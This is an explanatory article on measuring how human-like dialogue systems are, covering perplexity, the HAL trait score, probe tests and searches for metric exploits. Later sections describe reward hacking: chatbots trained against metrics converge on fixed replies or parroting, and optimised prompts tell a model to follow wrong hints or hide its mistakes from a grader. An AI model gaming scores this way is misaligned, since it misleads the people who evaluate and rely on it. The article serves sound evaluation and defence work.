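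Later work shows that some limited discriminators can do better. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), the distance is zero only for identical distributions if weighted sums of the available discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes cases where a small neural net distance means that the distributions are close, if some setting of the generator reproduces the real data exactly. A developer can't assume that a generator can reproduce human conversation exactly, and so has to test a dialogue discriminator instead of relying on these guarantees.

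### Scoring the probability of real human replies

All the metrics so far score replies that the system wrote. A developer can instead take a real conversation, stop before a person's next reply, and calculate how probable that reply is according to the model:

score = average of log Q(human reply | context)

Researchers usually report this as perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log probability per token (a word or part of a word). Lower is better. A perplexity of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

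Restyling the system's output cannot improve this score, because the score is calculated on the words people wrote. A filter that puts every reply in lower case and adds "lol" has no effect. Favouring one safe reply doesn't help either. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to "I do that all the time" is unavailable for the many other things people said. As Pimentel and colleagues note, the measure differs from the KL divergence between human text and the model's only by a constant, so on average a model scores best when it matches the human distribution exactly.

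Learning human style does legitimately improve the score, however. The log probability of a reply is the log probability of its style plus the log probability of the rest given that style, so a model can raise its score by predicting either part better. In experiments by Naous and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had a perplexity of 15.3 on users' messages when prompted to act as a user, and 3.3 after training on real users' messages. Its F1 score for criticising at the right moments rose only from 72 to 74, so much of the drop in perplexity probably came from learning how users write. In the 4-billion-parameter model, both measures improved a lot. Another version of the larger model, which wrote private thoughts and a rating of the assistant before each message, had a lower perplexity of 3.1 but an F1 score of only 70.

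The measure can also miss bad output, because it does not examine what the system sends. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) describe a system that draws on a good predictive model only 1% of the time and produces garbage the other 99%. Every human reply keeps at least a hundredth of the probability the good model gave it, so its log probability falls by at most log 100, or about 4.61. Over a 200-token reply, that raises perplexity by no more than 2.3%. The paper's example concerned images, where the loss is spread over thousands of pixels. The measure is more likely to reveal the problem in short chat messages, since the same mixture could raise the perplexity of a ten-token reply by 58%.

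Perplexity can also underrate a good system. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a nearly perfect system has infinite perplexity if it can never produce one of the sentences in the test set. They also criticise measuring perplexity under one setting of a model and human ratings under another, which can make it seem that a single system is both varied and good.

Every prediction in this test also follows a real conversation, but in use the system continues from its own earlier replies. Pillutla and colleagues note that a model's predictions can differ considerably from human ones after its own text. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous and colleagues, 2025) therefore supplements perplexity with tests of how a simulated user opens a conversation, reveals what it wants over several turns, and stops when a real user would. Perplexity also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial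 systems don't provide, and the paper lists no perplexity for Gemini.

Perplexity is still a useful check on a system trained with some other reward. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) compared a simulator's perplexity on real marketing conversations before and after reinforcement learning. The perplexity improved slightly, which suggests that the training had not made the simulator talk less like real customers.

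### Three routes to an undeserved score

A system can earn a high score with human style and no substance if the metric's features describe how a reply sounds but not whether it fits the context. Such replies are hard to catch when read on their own, because each one could have come from a person.

A system can also get a high score with text unlike any human's. If neither people nor the system used in training ever gave a certain reply, both probabilities in the formula for the optimal discriminator are 0, and the formula gives 0/0. The optimal score is then undefined, but a trained discriminator still returns a number, which may be high. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are effective ways of finding such replies, though a person would usually recognise immediately that they weren't human.

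The remaining way to game the metric is to match a few statistics, such as average length, across a collection of replies. This can work even if no single reply sounds human, as the mixture of five-word and fifteen-word replies shows. A developer who reads a handful of replies might notice nonsense, but would need to look at the full spread of lengths to notice the mixture.

For each kind of metric, the table lists a bad system that could score well. Inspecting a metric on paper should produce examples like these.

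| Metric | A bad system that could score well | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a human reply | Writes "just add salt" where the person wrote "just add water", and copies the other 11 words | Human style without substance |
| Tone of the reply alone | Opens every reply with the same warm sentence about itself | Human style without substance |
| Ten average properties of the text | Sends real human replies to the wrong people | Matching a few statistics |
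| FBD | Sends replies on the right topic with the wrong facts, if the vectors reflect topic more than truth | Human style without substance |
| Discriminator trained once and then fixed | Sends odd text of a kind absent from the training examples | Text unlike any human's |
| Probability of real human replies | Predicts people well but sends garbage most of the time | None of the three, since the metric ignores what the system sends |

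Combining two metrics helps only if a bad system that scores well on one scores badly on the other. A system that sends human replies to the wrong people gets a perfect score on the ten average properties and also passes a discriminator that never receives the context, so using both adds no protection. Measuring how much probability the system assigns to real human replies would expose it. Because it ignores the context, it gives "just add water" no more probability after a message about salty soup than after one about a wedding.

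## A human-likeness score made of sixteen traits

*HAL* follows one metric from raw conversations to a trained model. Masum Hasan, Junjie Zhao and Ehsan Hoque of the University of Rochester published it in January 2026, and its code, data and weights are public. They had role-play in mind, such as simulating patients for medical students to practise on, so sounding human is part of the aim.

### From 557 games to sixteen statements

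Hasan, Zhao and Hoque started with the transcripts from Jones and Bergen's Turing test and dropped every game in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557 of 1,116 games. They gave GPT-5 both conversations from each game and asked it to pick the human and write three to five general statements about what distinguished that person from the machine. They chose GPT-5 because it picked correctly in 64.81% of games, more often than the five other models they tried.

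This produced 2,735 statements, nearly five per game, many of them near-duplicates. Grouping similar statements gave 53 clusters, which a language model merged into 32, such as "Uses lowercase texting style." GPT-5 had picked the wrong witness in about a third of the games, so many of the statements must describe a machine it had mistaken for a person. The list is therefore a set of guesses about what makes a conversation human, which the next step tests against the true labels.

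In that step, an LLM judge (GPT-5 again) reads one dialogue at a time and rates each statement from 1, mostly absent, to 5, clearly present. A 3 can mean that the trait is either partly present or not relevant. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore everything the other speaker says, but the judge can't rate a statement such as "Builds on the other person's message and context" without reading that message.

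Logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate the human witnesses' ratings from the machines'. The authors kept the sixteen statements with the largest weights, positive or negative, and fitted the weights again. The score of a dialogue is

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ − 2.662

where each a is a rating and each w its weight. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the witness is human, so 0 means even odds and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. (The paper labels the model's output as the probability of an AI witness, but its training formula and results make sense only the other way round.)

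On games not used to fit it, the regression classified the witness correctly 77.47% of the time with the 32 ratings and 77.12% with the sixteen. The human interrogators had been right in 54.58% of the same games. They had the easier task of comparing two witnesses, but the regression had learned from hundreds of labelled examples. Those labels made a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, picked the human in only 40.41% of pairs, worse than guessing, yet a regression on its ratings was right 73.92% of the time. Its ratings contained useful information, and fitting the regression to the labels showed which traits indicated a person.

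### Scoring two invented replies

Suppose two systems answer the message about the oversalted soup. The first writes "oh no lol i do taht all teh time", which is casual but offers no help. The second writes "Thin the soup with unsalted broth, adding a little at a time and tasting as you go. How much soup did you make?", which is helpful and fairly formal. HAL scores whole dialogues, so each reply stands for a full conversation in that style. The weights in the table are HAL's, and the ratings are invented but follow the judge's instructions.

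| Trait | Weight | Casual, empty | Formal, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and casual, no over-explaining | 1.3736 | 5 | 2 |
| Small typos and informal grammar | 0.7079 | 5 | 1 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.4703 | 5 | 1 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.3429 | 1 | 1 |
| Builds on the other person's message | 0.3124 | 2 | 5 |
| Impatience, ends the chat quickly | 0.2563 | 1 | 1 |
| Admits not knowing | 0.1217 | 1 | 1 |
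| Stays on topic and steers the conversation | −0.1819 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct, concrete answers about self | −0.1905 | 2 | 1 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.2189 | 4 | 1 |
| Emojis and playful spellings | −0.2474 | 1 | 1 |
| Playful humour | −0.3120 | 2 | 1 |
| Refers to immediate context or recent activity | −0.3562 | 1 | 3 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.4266 | 1 | 5 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.5006 | 1 | 1 |
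| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.7266 | 5 | 3 |
| **Score, after subtracting 2.662** | | **3.85** | **−4.21** |

The empty reply scores 8.07 points higher than the helpful one. Brevity, typos and lower case add 8.83 points to its lead, and the other traits together slightly reduce it. If the helpful reply kept its advice and its question but matched the empty reply's brevity, typing, slang and phrasing, its score would rise from −4.21 to 2.51. It would still lose, because the follow-up question lowers its score by 1.71 points. Without the question, it would score 4.22 and win.

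The same pattern holds for any set of ratings. Raising brevity, lower case and typos from 1 to 5 adds 10.2 points, while raising "builds on the other person's message" from 1 to 5 adds 1.2. Three other traits that concern attention to the conversation (follow-up questions, staying on topic and referring to the immediate context) have negative weights. Raising all four attention traits from 1 to 5 lowers the score by 2.6 points. None of the sixteen traits measures whether what the speaker says is true.

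For comparison, the paper also reports scores for 146 dialogues from a separate study of cancer communication, half with human patient actors and half with an AI patient. The human dialogues scored 3.02 points higher on average, so a system could close a gap that size by gaining about 1.2 rating points on each of the three typing traits. The test shows that the score works on conversations quite unlike the Turing-test games. But the AI patient ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and only 13 people played the human patients, so the result depends on how a few people talk.

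### Why sensible traits have negative weights

Idiomatic phrasing, humour, slang and follow-up questions were all on GPT-5's list of human traits, yet each has a negative weight. Each weight describes how the odds change when one rating changes and the other fifteen stay the same, but traits that usually occur together rarely change one at a time. The negative weight on idiomatic phrasing therefore doesn't mean that the people in the games wrote less idiomatically than the machines.

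A tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, shows the effect with American wages from 1985. Wages rise with age in the data, but a model that includes both age and years of work experience gives age a negative weight. Refitting the model on different parts of the data sometimes gives age the positive weight and experience the negative one. A version that discourages large weights makes both positive and fits the data about as well.

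With two traits and ordinary linear regression, the reversal follows from a formula in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026). After rescaling all the variables to the same spread, the weight of the trait more weakly related to the outcome is

weight = (r_weak − r_strong × r) / (1 − r²)

where r_weak and r_strong are the two traits' correlations with the outcome and r is their correlation with each other. Suppose slang has a correlation of 0.3 with being human, brevity has 0.5, and the two have 0.8 with each other. The weight of slang is then (0.3 − 0.4)/0.36, or about −0.28, even though slang on its own is a sign of a person. Logistic regression can reverse signs in the same way.

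Some of the negative weights may instead reflect how the machines in the games behaved. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier report of the same study, prints the full persona prompt, which told some AI witnesses to use slang, ask questions back and be a bit humorous. In those games, slang and questions may have been signs of a machine. A trait that is unrelated to who is human can also get a weight because it corrects for noise in another trait. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), one feature mixes the signal with noise and a second contains only the noise, so the best estimate subtracts the second from the first. People and machines with the persona both wrote short casual messages, so the regression could have given slang a negative weight to offset some of the machines' messages.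 Anyone with the public data could test these explanations by fitting each trait alone and refitting the full model on different halves of the games.

The judge may increase the overlap between traits, because it rates all sixteen in one answer and its general impression of a dialogue can affect every rating. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this halo effect in twelve LLM judges that scored essays, and found an average residual correlation of 0.26 between traits. Some human raters showed a stronger halo effect than the judges did. Nobody has measured the effect for HAL's dialogues.

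The total score can still be reliable even if individual weights are not, as long as the traits keep occurring together as they did in the games. Training a system to raise the score can change that pattern. For example, the negative weight on follow-up questions may have been a harmless correction for something else in the games, but as part of a reward it encourages a system to stop asking them.

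### Training on the score

To train models, the researchers wrote 1,800 fictional patients, each with a biography, a medical condition and a reason for seeing a doctor. Eight language models wrote whole conversations between these patients and a doctor, seven per patient, and the judge scored the patient's side. Whenever two conversations about the same patient differed clearly in score, the higher-scoring one became the preferred example, which produced 7,175 pairs. The researchers then trained seven open models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs. No person checked whether the preferred conversations were better in any other respect.

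Scores rose for all seven models, with no clear relation to model size, and most were still rising when training stopped. Most averages remained negative, which the paper attributes to the difference between medical visits and Turing-test chat. The score's zero point clearly does not carry over from that chat to medical visits. A dialogue rated 1 on every trait would score −2.24, and all eight models that wrote the training conversations averaged lower, between −2.69 and −5.38.

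The authors compared the sixteen ratings for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, before and after training. "Brief and casual", the trait with the largest weight, changed most. Ratings for brevity, follow-up questions, staying on topic and direct answers about oneself also varied less between dialogues after training, while those for slang and references to recent activity varied more. The authors do not consider these observations conclusive. Lost variety would matter for a patient simulator, however, because real patients differ in how much they talk and how many questions they ask.

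A loss of variety is a known risk of preference training. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, work out what reward would lead a model to give each reply as often as people do. For a context x and a reply y, the reward has to equal

β × log(P(y | x) / Q(y | x)) + a constant for each context

where P is the human probability, Q is the model's probability before training, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. HAL's score is a rough estimate of such a ratio, because logistic regression estimates the log odds of human against machine. But it compares people with the machines in the Turing test, not with the model in training. DPO also learns only which of two dialogues scored higher, so nothing tells the model to stop once it is as brief as a person. Yuan and colleagues found that DPO can lower human-likeness even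 when people wrote every answer and chose the better ones. Their models became better at predicting which answers people prefer and worse at predicting what people write.

### Did people find the trained model more human?

Sixty-nine people recruited online played a doctor, chatted with two simulated patients side by side, and judged which was more human. Removing faulty records left 326 comparisons among three models. With partial credit for "likely" answers and ties, the trained Qwen2.5-14B won 61.78% of its comparisons, the same model before training won 53.62%, and GPT-4o-mini won 34.29%. Based on the study's Elo ratings, which predict the result of a direct contest, the trained model would beat its untrained version about 55% of the time. People noticed the difference, so the training did more than raise the proxy, but its effect was modest.

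The advantage did not carry over to speech. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 59 clinicians and students each talked to two animated patients, one running on HAL's model and one on GPT-4o-mini. Of these participants, 54% found GPT-4o-mini more natural and human, 22% found HAL more so, and the rest noticed no difference. Lower case and typos are lost in speech, which may explain part of the reversal, although listeners can still notice brevity. The scenarios and participants also differed from those in the text study. The trainees' own communication scores were almost identical with the two models, at 0.438 and 0.437.

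Hasan, Zhao and Hoque report that training did not harm the models' general performance, based on two tests of emotional intelligence, EmoBench and EQBench3. Qwen2.5-14B rose slightly on both parts of EmoBench, from 0.38 to 0.40 and from 0.66 to 0.67, but fell from 54.65 to 52.25 on EQBench3, where some smaller models improved considerably. These results don't suggest that the models became worse, but neither test measures whether a simulated patient keeps to the facts of the case. The score's weights leave ample room for gaming by style, and the study doesn't establish whether training exploited this.

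### Reading a rise in the score

Because the score is a simple sum, a developer can break any rise into its parts:

change in score = sum over traits of (weight × change in average rating)

Suppose training raises a simulated patient's average for "brief and casual" from 3 to 5 and lowers its average for follow-up questions from 4 to 1. The score rises by 2.75 + 1.28 = 4.03 points, more than the gap between human and AI patients in the cancer study. The two trait scores show that the patient now says little and asks no follow-up questions, although the total alone suggests a large gain in human-likeness. A single probability from a discriminator would not show which traits had changed.

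However, the breakdown covers only the listed traits. If the patient also began to report the wrong symptoms in the same short, casual messages, all sixteen ratings could stay the same.

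## Testing the metric on replies that ought to fail

Before training a model against the metric, a developer can look for blind spots by scoring degenerate replies, which are plainly bad but may still score well. One example is the same sentence sent in every conversation. The developer can write degenerate replies by hand in an afternoon or have a program search for them, which takes more computing but can find failures that nobody expected.

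### Probes written by hand

The test needs a few hundred contexts from the kind of conversation the system will have, each with a human reply that raters consider good. The developer replaces or alters every reply in the same way, scores both versions in the same context, and counts how often the new version scores higher. The table shows five such probes for the message about the soup, to which the friend replied "oh no lol, I do that all the time. just add water".

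| Probe | Example | What it isolates | The metric passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pleasantry for every context | "haha nice! how are you?" | Whether a reply has to depend on the context at all | The human reply almost always wins |
| Copy of the context | "I put twice the salt in the soup. Can I save it?" | Whether repeating the context's words counts as relevance | The human reply almost always wins |
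| Human reply from another conversation | "yeah the 8:15 is always late" | Fit to the context, with human style unchanged | The original wins far more than half the time |
| Scrambled word order | "just lol the water no add I time oh all that do" | Word order, with vocabulary unchanged | The original almost always wins |
| Punctuation removed | "oh no lol I do that all the time just add water" | Sensitivity to surface style | The score barely changes |

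The most direct test of whether style alone gets a high score is to pair each context with a reply from another conversation. Shuffling replies among contexts leaves their length, casing and slang unchanged, so a metric that measures only style will score the wrong reply higher than the original about half the time. With 200 contexts, chance can move that figure by about seven percentage points either way. Some replies, such as "yeah, probably", fit almost anywhere, so even a perfect metric won't always pick the original. A few people need to read the shuffled replies and count how many fit their new contexts.

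How to interpret the punctuation probe depends on what the system is for. Removing the commas from an assistant's advice doesn't make the advice worse. But a user simulator should punctuate about as often as real users do, so a change in score may be appropriate for a metric that evaluates simulators.

A separate test should check for length bias, which Kannan and Vinyals found in their email discriminator. For example, the test could add an irrelevant sentence to every human reply.

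A discriminator also needs some checks to which the right answer is known in advance. Li and colleagues, who trained a chatbot against one discriminator and evaluated it with others, tested their evaluators on four such cases:

- human dialogues against other human dialogues, where the accuracy should be 50%
- machine dialogues against other machine dialogues, where it should also be 50%
- human dialogues against random utterances, where it should be 100%
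- human dialogues against the same dialogues with each reply replaced by the turn that came after it, where it should again be 100%

Replacing the reply with a later turn is a demanding test, because the wrong reply is usually on the right topic. Li and colleagues averaged each evaluator's distance from the correct accuracy over the four cases. The evaluator they used for their main results had an average error of 0.193, and the best had 0.152. Both were not much better than guessing at random, which would give an average error of 0.25, since its accuracy would match the correct value in the two 50% cases and be off by 0.5 in the other two.

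The same experiments show how this can mislead. A chatbot that picked its words by random sampling fooled the evaluator 37% of the time, while the best chatbot trained to fool a discriminator did so only 10% of the time. But the sampled replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how accurately an evaluator could tell a chatbot's replies from randomly drawn human replies. The evaluator was 68% accurate for the sampling chatbot and 95% accurate for the trained one, so the sampled replies looked a good deal like random ones. But high accuracy on this test doesn't prove that replies fit the context. It was 94% for a standard chatbot of a type known for dull, generic answers, perhaps because stock answers are easy to recognise.

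Probes can also show that human raters are being asked a weak question. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's chatbot Meena and a program called GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of GenericBot's replies sensible in context, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a dialogue model from Microsoft. The Google team therefore also asked whether each sensible reply was specific to its context. "That's nice" is not a specific reply to "I love tennis", but a remark about Roger Federer is. Crowdworkers judged 39% of DialoGPT's replies specific and none of GenericBot's. Averaging the percentages for sensible and specific replies put DialoGPT ahead, by 51% to 35%.

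### What simple probes revealed about ADEM

Lowe and colleagues presented ADEM in 2017 as a step towards an automatic Turing test. ADEM turns the context, the human reference and the reply into vectors c, r and r̂, and calculates

score = (c·Mr̂ + r·Nr̂ − α) / β

where M and N are matrices learned from human ratings, and α and β bring the scores into the range from 1 to 5. When Lowe and colleagues averaged the scores for each source of replies, the correlation with human ratings was 0.95, although there were only four sources and one of them was people. The paper also contained a less encouraging result. When the team trained ADEM on three of the sources and tested it on replies from the fourth, the correlation for single replies averaged 0.145, down from 0.43. Anyone using ADEM on a new chatbot would be in that position.

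Two years later, Sai and colleagues ran simple tests on Twitter conversations whose replies had an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5. They first gave ADEM the reference itself as the reply, and the average score was 2.75. Reversing the order of the words left the average at 2.75, and the reversed reply outscored the original in 49% of cases. Removing the punctuation raised the average to 2.85, and the unpunctuated reply outscored the original in 64% of cases. People rated a sample of the unpunctuated replies 4.83. A copy of the context, used as the reply, averaged 3.03. The pleasantry "fantastic! how are you?" averaged 3.18 and outscored the true reply in 87% of conversations.

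One example shows how arbitrary single scores could be. The context was "do you want to watch a movie today?" and the reference was "will it rain tonight?". An exact copy of the reference scored 2.22, while the same words in reverse, starting with the question mark, scored 2.7.

The formula helps explain these results. Within one conversation, everything except the reply's vector, r̂, is fixed, so the score depends only on how far that vector extends in one direction. Sai and colleagues found that ADEM's vectors for 200,000 Twitter replies lay close together, which kept most scores near the average. If the vectors for contexts and references are also close together, that direction would hardly change between conversations, and one sentence could score well in nearly all of them.

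Ryan Lowe, ADEM's lead author, later reassessed the work on ML Retrospectives, a site where researchers discuss the flaws of their own papers. A student had sent the team ADEM's scores for 84 replies in seven groups. Short replies averaged 3.5 whether they were relevant or not, real human replies averaged 3.1, and "trash" averaged 2.9. Lowe thought the training data partly explained this bias toward short replies. The team had paid crowdworkers badly to write replies, and they had written the shortest ones that would be accepted. Oversampling longer replies had probably not removed the bias.

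Lowe also disclosed that the team had hand-picked the examples printed in the paper and left out a negative result. On the rated replies from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, ADEM's scores had shown no correlation with the human ratings. The paper won a best-paper award, yet Lowe knew of nobody who had used ADEM to evaluate a dialogue system. Eighty-four replies are too few to measure a bias precisely, but a test that small would have been enough to reveal a problem before publication.

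### Searching for replies that score too well

Hand-written probes cover only the failures someone has imagined. Kannan and Vinyals expected problems with a metric trained once on rated dialogues, since "researchers may naturally find its weaknesses". A developer can look for those weaknesses deliberately by having a program search for the highest-scoring replies and then asking people to read them.

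The simplest search needs no training. The developer collects a large stock of real human replies, scores all of them in each context, and keeps the one with the highest score. Since people wrote all the candidates, a top-scoring reply that doesn't fit the context got its score through human style without substance. Sai and colleagues did this with 470,000 replies from customer-service conversations on Twitter. ADEM gave the highest-scoring reply in each context an average of 3.93, compared with 2.75 for the true replies. Human annotators gave 250 of ADEM's top choices an average of 1.9. In one conversation, somebody asked whether the other person had graduated from high school that year, and the answer was no, two more years. ADEM gave the real next reply, a joke about being a youngster, 2.4 and gave "That is what sundays are for!" 3.6. People gave them 5 and 1, respectively.

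Reinforcement learning searches more widely, because the system can write replies that aren't in any existing collection. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used it to test six metrics in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*. They took Blenderbot, one of the best open chatbots at the time, and trained it on contexts from human conversations, using the score from the metric being tested as the reward.

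Deriu and colleagues made ten runs of 7,500 updates each for every metric on each of three datasets: DailyDialog (everyday conversations), Empathetic Dialogues (conversations about emotional experiences) and PersonaChat (strangers getting to know each other). They kept the run with the highest score, which is the right choice for a stress test because a developer wants to know the worst that can happen.

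None of the six metrics needs a human reference. USR Ret estimates whether a reply belongs with its context or came from elsewhere. USR MLM measures how predictable the reply's words are to a language model, and USR Full combines the two. MAUDE is trained to separate real replies from false ones. BLM is the probability that Blenderbot's language model gives the reply, and ATT is a discriminator.

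In all 18 combinations of metric and dataset, Blenderbot ended up with a degenerate strategy. In 13, it gave more or less the same reply to every context. In three, it repeated the context, sometimes changing "you" to "I", and in two, it filled a fixed template with words from the context. The table gives average scores on DailyDialog.

| Metric | Human replies | Blenderbot before training | Copy of the context | Strategy found by training |
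|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR Ret | 0.928 | 0.440 | 0.998 | 0.998 (parroting) |
| USR MLM | 0.409 | 0.426 | 0.811 | 0.505 (fixed reply) |
| USR Full | 7.904 | 4.951 | 9.429 | 7.091 (template) |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.664 | 0.921 | 0.985 (fixed reply) |
| BLM | 0.183 | 0.096 | 0.233 | 0.239 (fixed reply) |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.435 (fixed reply) |

Across the three datasets, 15 of the 18 strategies scored higher than human replies. The human scores on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues may contain a copying error, because for five of the six metrics the paper prints identical numbers for people and for a chatbot called BERT-Rank. The conclusion doesn't depend on those two datasets, because five of the six strategies also scored higher than people on PersonaChat, where the numbers differ.

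Most of the fixed replies were ordinary small talk. MAUDE gave a score of 0.985 to "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?", which Blenderbot sent even to someone who had just mentioned a meeting with a superior. Against BLM on Empathetic Dialogues, Blenderbot told everyone that it was sorry to hear that and asked what had happened. A person could have written either reply, and either would be kind and sensible in some conversations. A developer who saw one of these replies once would have no reason for concern, but would notice the problem after seeing it in twenty conversations.

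The templates could be worse than irrelevant. In an example from Empathetic Dialogues, someone said a presentation had gone well and that being so prepared had made them more confident. Blenderbot, trained against USR Full, denied having gained any confidence, said "i'm sorry to hear that", and asked what they meant. This reply scored 9.07, higher than the human average of 7.61.

The search also missed exploits that a hand-written probe found immediately. On DailyDialog, copying the context scored 0.811 from USR MLM, twice the human average and far above the fixed reply training had settled on. With USR Full, copying scored 9.429, while the template found by training scored below human replies, which on its own might have made the metric look robust. A search that finds nothing may have stopped too early or gone in an unhelpful direction. Developers should therefore run the hand-written probes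 as well, and report how many searches they ran and how long each lasted.

Some of the sorting can be automated. Deriu and colleagues labelled a strategy a fixed reply if one sentence made up more than 70% of the output, and parroting if the replies' BLEU score against the context exceeded 0.2. They recognised templates by varied replies built from a small vocabulary that overlapped with the context. These rules identified the strategy in 13 of the 18 cases. Most of the others were fixed replies that Blenderbot varied slightly, so someone still has to read the output.

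### How a metric trained to resist attacks failed

ATT's failure is the most surprising, because Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, had designed it to withstand this kind of search. In each round, they trained a generator from scratch to fool the discriminator, then retrained the discriminator on replies from that round and all earlier ones. An early generator succeeded with mock-biblical nonsense, and later ones produced more fluent replies. After about 30 rounds, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above 75% against all of them.

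ATT also did well in tests with other systems, picking the human reply over a parroted one 97% of the time. A discriminator without the adversarial training had reached 98%, so that training doesn't explain ATT's resistance to parroting. The training helped mainly against generators trained to attack ATT, where its worst-case accuracy was 85%, compared with 52% for the ordinary discriminator.

Blenderbot nevertheless produced replies that ATT scored far above human ones. On DailyDialog it produced a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and phrases such as "freaking out!", and on PersonaChat a similar string with numbers and swearing. The PersonaChat string scored 0.813, while human replies averaged 0.0024. These strings are unlike anything a human would write, so they differ from the small talk that scored well on MAUDE and BLM, which had human style but no substance.

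Gao and colleagues had noticed a related weakness during development. With a single discriminator, their generator tended to produce one pattern that worked in almost any context. So they added a second model that checks whether a reply belongs with its context, and varied the randomness of the generator's word choice. These measures protected ATT against the patterns their own generator produced, but not against a different pattern in Blenderbot's replies.

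Unfamiliar conversations may also have contributed. ATT was trained on Reddit comments, and Deriu and colleagues used it unchanged on three datasets that read differently. It gave human replies on DailyDialog and PersonaChat scores close to zero, so it was hardly working there even before the attack. Although the experiment doesn't show how ATT would have done on Reddit, it shows that a developer should test a metric on the conversations it will score, even if its creators have already tested it elsewhere.

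### What has changed since 2022

Deriu and colleagues wrote that there was no known remedy. Since then, many developers have replaced small trained metrics with LLM judges, which handle some of the old probes better. *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024), for example, tested metrics on replies that share words with the context but don't fit it, such as answering a question about a girlfriend at school by asking about old school friends. It reports that USR's scores on such replies correlated only weakly with human ratings, while LLM-based scorers did best among the existing methods.

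Bland and repetitive replies remained hard for judges to catch for longer. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) tested judges on dialogues made deliberately worse. Commercial models were better than open ones at noticing damage to a dialogue's coherence, but most judges had trouble when a speaker repeated an utterance, echoed the other speaker or gave generic answers. These faults are similar to the strategies that Blenderbot found. The judges in that study are now several generations old, so a developer should rerun these tests on the model that will do the judging.

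More recent searches for adversarial replies have also succeeded. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024), a language model wrote the replies, and every dialogue metric tested was vulnerable to them. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested fixed replies with GPT-4 as the judge. Plain ones won fewer than 1% of comparisons, but one refined by search won 86.5%. A judge can therefore pass the pleasantry probe and still be fooled by a reply refined through search.

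Some judges that compare a solution with a reference answer accept empty or meaningless text as correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that adding examples of such text to a judge's training data greatly reduced the problem. This remedy is partial because it works for exploits that the developer already knows about, so it helps to have a search that describes the exploits it finds.

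### Searching for exploits in readable words

After reinforcement learning, the exploit is stored in the system's weights, and the developer has to infer it from the replies. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, keep the weights fixed and search over system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. They use an existing tool called GEPA, in which one language model carries out a batch of tasks under the current prompt. A second model reads the prompt, the replies and their scores, then rewrites the prompt to raise the score. GEPA keeps the new version if it scores better on the same batch, and repeats the process until its budget runs out. Because only the written instructions change, a prompt that exploits the score will usually describe how.

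Biddulph and Carroll tried this on three tasks with flaws that they knew about:

- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint.
- In conversations with users who held delusional beliefs, the score rewarded agreement, but only if the user was someone who trusted AI too readily.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to criticise its own solution, and the grader read the criticism, so hiding mistakes paid off.

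The multiple-choice test used six kinds of hint, and the paper prints the highest-scoring prompt for each. With these prompts, the model followed the wrong hint in 94% to 100% of cases. The score GEPA was raising reached 0.86 to 0.90 out of 1, while a score for correct answers was 0.38 to 0.40. The instructions in the prompts are explicit. One is to repeat the model's earlier answer "even if factually wrong", and another is to look for a symbol beside one of the options and choose that option whatever the question.

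For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same model by reinforcement learning and read the reasoning it wrote before answering. Among models that often exploited the score, an LLM checking for exploits found them more consistently in GEPA's prompts than in the trained models' reasoning. Deleting the instructions that described the exploits reduced the exploitation and improved true performance. The prompts also contained a lot of padding, which a language model could remove. It cut one prompt from 742 characters to 208, leaving mostly the exploit, and the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

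The method also needs fewer replies from the model than reinforcement learning, which used 20 to 160 times as many. But in two of the three tasks no prompt scored as highly as the trained models did, so a prompt search can miss exploits that training would find. The models that rewrote the prompts tended not to suggest exploits until Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for them. A prompt may omit a bad habit that the model already has, because the model produces it without instruction. In rare cases a prompt encouraged an exploit without naming it.

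None of the three tasks involved a dialogue metric, but the method would be easy to apply to one, with the contexts as the tasks and the metric as the score. With the sixteen-trait score from *HAL*, the highest-scoring prompt would probably tell the model to write a few words in lower case, include a typo and ask no questions. A developer could see the problem by reading that prompt, without running the training. Prompt search is less likely than reinforcement learning to find the kind of gibberish that defeated ATT, because a model following readable instructions mostly writes fluent text.

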